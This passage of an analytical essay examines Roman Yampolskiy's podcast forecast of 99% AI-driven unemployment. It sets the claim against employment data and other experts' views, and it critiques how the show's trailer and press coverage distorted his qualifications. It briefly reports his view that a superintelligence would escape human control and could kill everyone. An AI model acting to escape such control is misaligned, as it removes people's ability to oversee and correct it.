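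Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find an effect on graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first with enough AI in workplaces for the damage to be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

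The Budget Lab at Yale University took a broader approach and compared the mix of occupations before and after ChatGPT. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in jobs exposed to AI should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which summarises the lab's first report, says this share stayed remarkably steady over 33 months. A year later, the lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

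These results can both be true. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and takes one in a café adds to the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, but Fairlie and Wu would count that person as employed. Fairlie and Wu also used a government survey with a much smaller sample than ADP's records, so they could miss a modest effect in a narrow group. Most plausibly, AI has made it harder for some young people to enter some professions but has not yet detectably changed total employment.

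Layoff announcements add little evidence for the forecast. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in 2026 while planning at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI, and several other technology companies linked job cuts to what AI can do. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any job cuts, and that layoffs help pay for AI.

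None of this refutes Yampolskiy, because he expects the collapse to follow AGI, which by his own dates is still to come. The evidence does bear on the video phone question. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold, while total employment hardly changed. Employers have so far adopted AI much more slowly than developers have improved it.

### The dispute over mass job loss

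Several prominent people in AI also expect heavy job losses, though they were speaking about mass unemployment generally, not about Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. According to *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026), he had not changed his mind a year later, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, thought it would take only 18 months. Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. Geoffrey Hinton, who appeared on Bartlett's podcast three months before Yampolskiy, expected AI to take over routine intellectual work and suggested plumbing as a career.

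These forecasts are alarming but much less extreme than Yampolskiy's. Half of entry-level office jobs is a small fraction of all jobs, and Hinton's advice makes sense only if plumbers will still have work.

Yann LeCun thinks even the smaller forecasts are wrong. Angelo reports that LeCun told Axios that nothing about AI is "qualitatively different" from earlier technological revolutions and that it is one more set of tools to make people more efficient. Many economists doubt the warnings for similar reasons, and the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards has also argued against predictions of mass job loss. LeCun advised people to listen to economists and ignore chief executives, who benefit when their products sound powerful.

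LeCun also called the warnings "extremely destructive", and said some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and then wipe out humanity. He urged them to go to university anyway. Angelo found no research on how such warnings affect school students, but cited a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The harm is plausible, but it doesn't affect whether a forecast is true. Yampolskiy runs no AI company, so LeCun's point about commercial motives applies less to him, though he took his 2027 date partly from people who run such companies.

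In May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and that he was "delighted to be wrong". He was describing only the pace so far, and he too has a product to sell. Still, he knew better than almost anybody what the models could do, and he overestimated how quickly employers would act on it. Yampolskiy's short timetable also depends on a judgement of how quickly employers will act.

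Yampolskiy replies to the comparison with earlier technology by saying that AI is a new worker, not a tool. A tool makes a person more productive, so employers may want more people to use it, but a new worker who costs almost nothing competes with people for their current jobs and for any jobs the technology creates. In 2026 AI still looked like a tool in at least one exposed profession, software engineering. Axios reported that advertisements for software engineers on the recruitment site Indeed had risen by more than 18% in a year, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 4.3%. LinkedIn's chief economist credited AI with about 1.3 million new job postings. If Yampolskiy is right, AI will fill openings like these once it can work without supervision.

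## How Bartlett presented the claims and how others reacted

Yampolskiy qualified his jobs forecast twice in the interview. About 20 seconds after giving the 99% figure, he doubted that employers would deploy the technology quickly, and near the end he accepted a gradual rise over 20 years. The show's publicity and most of the journalists who covered the interview left out both points.

### The title and description

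Yampolskiy never listed the five jobs in the title. When Bartlett asked what work would remain, he named only accounting, saying that somebody like Warren Buffett would keep a human accountant. He compared this to some Americans paying more for goods made in the US, which he called "almost a fetish". He also wondered whether people could sell their knowledge of what it is like to be themselves, and answered "Maybe not, not a big market". He said "there is no plan B" for people looking for a safe career.

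For the audio version, The Diary Of A CEO added "Proof We're Living In a Simulation" to the title, although in the trailer Yampolskiy says only "I think we are in one". In the episode description, Bartlett's team wrote that the world was heading for "global collapse" or even World War III, and that superintelligence could cause the collapse by 2027. Yampolskiy predicted neither World War III nor a collapse by 2027. The team had some basis for its claim, because he did say that superintelligence would follow AGI "almost immediately", and he thinks nobody could control it. The description also has AI releasing a deadly virus, whereas in Yampolskiy's scenario a person uses an AI tool to design the virus and then releases it.

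### The trailer and the rerun

The trailer lasts about a minute and a half, and its editors changed the jobs forecast by reordering it. In the conversation, as Sozai transcribed it, Yampolskiy discussed cheap AI labour, then robots, and then gave the 99% figure. He next brought up video phones and said that people "may have a lot more time with jobs", but that the capability to replace most people would still come very quickly. The trailer starts with that last statement, puts "In 2 years" in front of it, then goes straight to the 99% figure and leaves out the video phones.

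The editors also moved the phrase "in 5 years" so that it introduces the unemployment figure in the trailer. Yampolskiy had used it about robots, saying that "in 5 years all the physical labor can also be automated".

The trailer also includes his harshest remarks about a named person, which viewers hear before any evidence for them. He says that researchers published guardrails for AI a decade ago, that "they violated every single one", and that Sam Altman is "gambling 8 billion lives" to become richer and more powerful.

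The show was more restrained when it reissued 37 minutes of the interview on 22 May 2026 as *Most Replayed Moment* (The Diary of a CEO, 2026). The title includes the question "Will It Really Take All Jobs?", and the description refers to jobs that AI "might replace", without mentioning the 99% figure, collapse or world war. The description also leaves out Yampolskiy's doubt about deployment, but he raised it so soon after the 99% figure that an editor would have to cut an extract quite deliberately to include one without the other. In the description, the show also asks whether it is too late to "regain control", although Yampolskiy had told Bartlett that people still had it.

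### Bartlett's questions

Bartlett was a better interviewer than his publicity suggests. When Yampolskiy said he wanted to stop superintelligence from killing everyone, Bartlett called it "quite a shocking statement" and asked for context. He also raised most of the standard objections: AI companies employ very clever people and have a duty to do no harm, somebody could unplug the system, displaced workers would find new careers, and China would build superintelligence anyway.

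Bartlett also tested the jobs forecast on his own occupation. Yampolskiy replied that a language model could read all of Yampolskiy's books, which Bartlett had not done, learn Bartlett's style from past episodes, and work out which questions had attracted the most viewers. Other software could generate the video. This was a good test because the audience knew what the job involved. But neither of them mentioned that Bartlett's job may fall under Yampolskiy's own exception for work where customers prefer a particular human, since many people listen to Bartlett because they like him.

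Bartlett's team left the point about deployment out of the trailer, although Bartlett had evidently understood it. About a minute after Yampolskiy made the point, Bartlett asked which jobs would survive if AGI arrived by 2027, "whether it's deployed or not".

Bartlett was weaker at following up. He asked for the most persuasive argument against Yampolskiy's perspective on the gap in understanding and power between people and a superintelligence. Yampolskiy chose the idea that people might keep up through brain implants or genetic engineering, and rejected it, arguing that silicon is faster and more resilient than biology. That objection was a convenient choice, since anyone who raises it already accepts that superintelligence is coming and that people would be outmatched without enhancement. A critic who thinks developers can learn to steer such a system would have chosen a different one.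 Bartlett had brought a paper of sceptics' arguments, but they moved on to the predictions for 2030 within about 90 seconds.

At one point Bartlett explained disagreement as a psychological problem. He suggested that people who hear that AI will take their jobs feel "mental discomfort" and respond with cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding conflicting beliefs. Yampolskiy agreed and described Uber drivers and professors who all insist that nobody can do what they do. Some people surely do reason like this, but the economists' objection from comparative advantage has nothing to do with people's pride in their work.

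Bartlett then supported his guest with a story about his own car, which had driven him around Los Angeles the day before, except for the parking. He believed driving was the biggest occupation in the world. (Farming is much bigger.)

Yampolskiy thought the economic side of life after work "seems easy", because free labour would make goods cheap enough to meet everybody's basic needs. He was more worried about what people would do all day, and how that would affect crime and pregnancy rates. He added that governments have no programmes for 99% unemployment. Bartlett didn't ask at this point who would own the machines, or why the owners would share what they produced. The question mattered because most people could be left with no money to buy even cheap goods.

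Bartlett never asked how Yampolskiy had arrived at 99%. When he returned to mass unemployment at 1:23:49, about six minutes before the end of the episode, Yampolskiy accepted a gradual rise over 20 years. That answer changes the forecast more than anything else Yampolskiy said in the interview.

Near the end of the interview, Bartlett said that critics have incentives to discredit his guest. Some do, especially at AI companies, but he was giving listeners a reason to dismiss objections that most of them had never heard. He and Yampolskiy also had incentives. The episode description links to a shop page for Yampolskiy's latest book, and Baggs, in *Steven Bartlett podcast*, reports that Bartlett once estimated his podcast income for the year at £20 million.

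### What the press did with it

Two reporters covered the interview on the day it came out. Nair (2025), in *AI expert reveals the only jobs that will still exist in 2030* for the entertainment site LADbible, wrote that AI would take 99% of jobs within five years, but ended with Yampolskiy's video phone example and his doubt about deployment. Shibu (2025) left both out of *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed*, published in the business magazine Entrepreneur. Its subheading refers to AGI being "developed and used by 2030", although Yampolskiy was confident about its development and had expressly doubted its use.

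Shibu also wrote, incorrectly, that Yampolskiy's forecast of 99% unemployment matched those of Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei. Amodei had warned of unemployment as high as 20%, and Hinton's remark about replacing "everybody" concerned white-collar jobs.

Burleigh's (2025) Fortune article, *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over*, set Amodei's 20% beside Yampolskiy's 99%, so readers could see how far apart they were. But the quotation in the headline comes from Yampolskiy's remarks about self-driving cars. He said that replacing drivers was "not even a question if it's possible", and the headline turns this into a certainty about all jobs. He had just said that people in every occupation make the same mistake as drivers, so he might well accept the wider claim about what is possible. Burleigh also wrote that Yampolskiy looked forward to 60 to 80 free hours a week as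 an upside and wasn't sure where people's money would come from, but in the interview Yampolskiy treated the free time as the "hard problem" and the money as the easy one.

Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030* gave the 99% figure without the doubt about deployment and began the quotation with "In five years", as in the trailer. Within four days of the interview, the Japanese blogger takorine-and (2025) repeated this version in *AI expert Roman Yampolsky warns of 99% job losses by 2030*, with a link to Windows Central.

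Windows Central also cited Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99.999999% chance that AI will end humanity. It wrote that he had given the figure "recently", although it had been in the press since spring 2024. Readers who saw both numbers in one article about the podcast could easily have assumed that he gave Bartlett both, which is probably one reason people associate the interview with a probability he never stated in it.

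The article opens with reports that the leading AI companies were "hitting a wall" because they were running out of good training data. If that had been true, AGI by 2027 would have been much less likely, but the article doesn't make the connection.

NDTV's *AI To Eliminate 99% Of Jobs By 2030, Warns Top Expert* (2025) also left out the doubt about deployment. It credits Yampolskiy with saying that work provides income, structure, status and community, and that societies would have to replace all four, but he didn't say this to Bartlett. Very similar wording appears in AllMind AI's *An AI safety pioneer says it could leave 99% of workers unemployed*, an automated summary of what seems to be Business Insider's article. NDTV may therefore have mistaken a journalist's commentary for Yampolskiy's words.

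A month after the interview, LADbible published a list of the five remaining jobs, which the interview had not included. Harker (2025), in *Expert warns 'only five jobs' will remain unaffected by AI by 2030*, listed personal services such as accountancy, handmade goods, work that draws on human experience, regulating AI, and explaining AI to others. The first two come from the interview, though Yampolskiy thought both markets would be tiny.

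Harker supported the third job, with counselling as the example, by quoting Yampolskiy's line that "you know better than anyone what it's like to be you". The quotation stops just before Yampolskiy asked whether anyone would pay for that knowledge and said probably not. For the regulators, Harker used a remark about delaying superintelligence, not employment. Harker gave no quotation for the last job. The example was somebody who helps a business adopt AI, but Yampolskiy had told Bartlett that designing AI agents for practical uses, then the most fashionable job in the field, would be gone in "a year or two".

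In April 2026, IBTimes UK's *He Coined the Term 'AI Safety'* listed four of these five jobs, again as Yampolskiy's own predictions. It was otherwise one of the more careful articles. It quotes his doubt about deployment, though it attributes the quote to the television station KRON4, and it explains that his warning is about capability, "not a fixed deadline". Its headline nevertheless says the reader's job "Has Five Years Left".

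None of these seven articles mentions the gradual rise over 20 years, and none quotes an economist or AI researcher responding to Yampolskiy. The other experts they cite were not discussing his claims, and most were included to show that others held similar views. Windows Central did mention Bill Gates's view that coders, biologists and energy experts would keep their jobs. Business Insider may have given a more balanced account. AllMind AI's summary mentions that the heads of Nvidia and Meta expected AI to change jobs more than eliminate them. Both companies profit from the spread of AI, so they were not neutral either.

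### Replies to the interview

No AI researcher or economist appears to have published a detailed reply to the interview. Yann LeCun has criticized job-loss warnings, but he directed that criticism at AI company chiefs.

The replies come mainly from people outside the field. Holistic News' *Superintelligence Will Destroy Humanity* praised Yampolskiy as "calm, analytical, and devoid of sensationalism", which fairly describes his manner but not the show's publicity. A week after the interview, a student blog at the Rotterdam School of Management used it to introduce a post about jobs. The post, *How the development of AGI will dramatically influence the labour markets* (2025), noted that ChatGPT had grown from an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023 to 700 million weekly users by August 2025. That is much faster than video phones spread, which suggests that the comparison with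 them may be too reassuring. But people can use a chatbot for help with emails and still keep their jobs, so the number of users is weak evidence of how soon employers will replace staff.

Specialists may have stayed silent because they already knew the arguments. A forum post about a different episode, *Tristan Harris Interview on AI Safety by Steven Bartlett*, said there was probably "nothing new" for people familiar with AI safety in the interview with Harris, a technology critic best known for his work on social media, but recommended it for friends, family and policymakers. Yampolskiy had been making his case in papers and interviews for years, and researchers who disagreed with him had little reason to repeat their objections because of a podcast. But Bartlett's audience was much larger than theirs. The Independent's *Steven Bartlett podcast Diary of CEO sharing harmful health claims*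 (2024) reported that the show as a whole had reached a billion views and listens.

### The BBC investigation and a later critic

The Independent covered a BBC investigation into how Bartlett treats his guests' claims. In December 2024, nine months before the Yampolskiy interview, *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast* reported that he had let guests make harmful health claims with little or no challenge. One guest had said that a keto diet, which is very low in carbohydrates, could treat cancer.

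According to the accompanying film, BBC World Service's *Steven Bartlett*, a reporter checked 15 full episodes from April to November with the help of four medical experts, and counted a claim as harmful if following the advice could harm a patient. The episodes averaged 14 such claims each. Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that it researches guests thoroughly, offers them freedom of expression and broadcasts a range of voices, including some the team disagrees with. It added that the BBC had looked at only a small share of nearly 400 episodes.

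The BBC checked only episodes about health, not the Yampolskiy interview, so its average can't be applied to episodes about AI. Doctors can also compare a claim about cancer with trial results, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast for 2030. But Bartlett moved on when Yampolskiy declined to put a probability on catastrophe, much as he did with a guest in the film. That guest claims that gluten can cause autism, and Bartlett is next heard asking what personal experiences had drawn him to working on health.

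Baggs reports that Lewis Goodall, a presenter of the podcast The News Agents, argued that regulation would make podcasters challenge conspiracy theorists or offer a right of reply, as broadcasters must. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist talking about his own subject, not a conspiracy theorist, but a right of reply would still have been useful, at least for Altman.

In August 2026 the show booked Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks the AI industry is wildly overhyped. This partly supports Flight Studio's claim about a range of voices, since listeners could hear a sceptic as well as people who fear AI. But the booking came 11 months after the Yampolskiy interview, and a separate episode is a poor substitute for having someone in the studio to ask Yampolskiy where the 99% came from.
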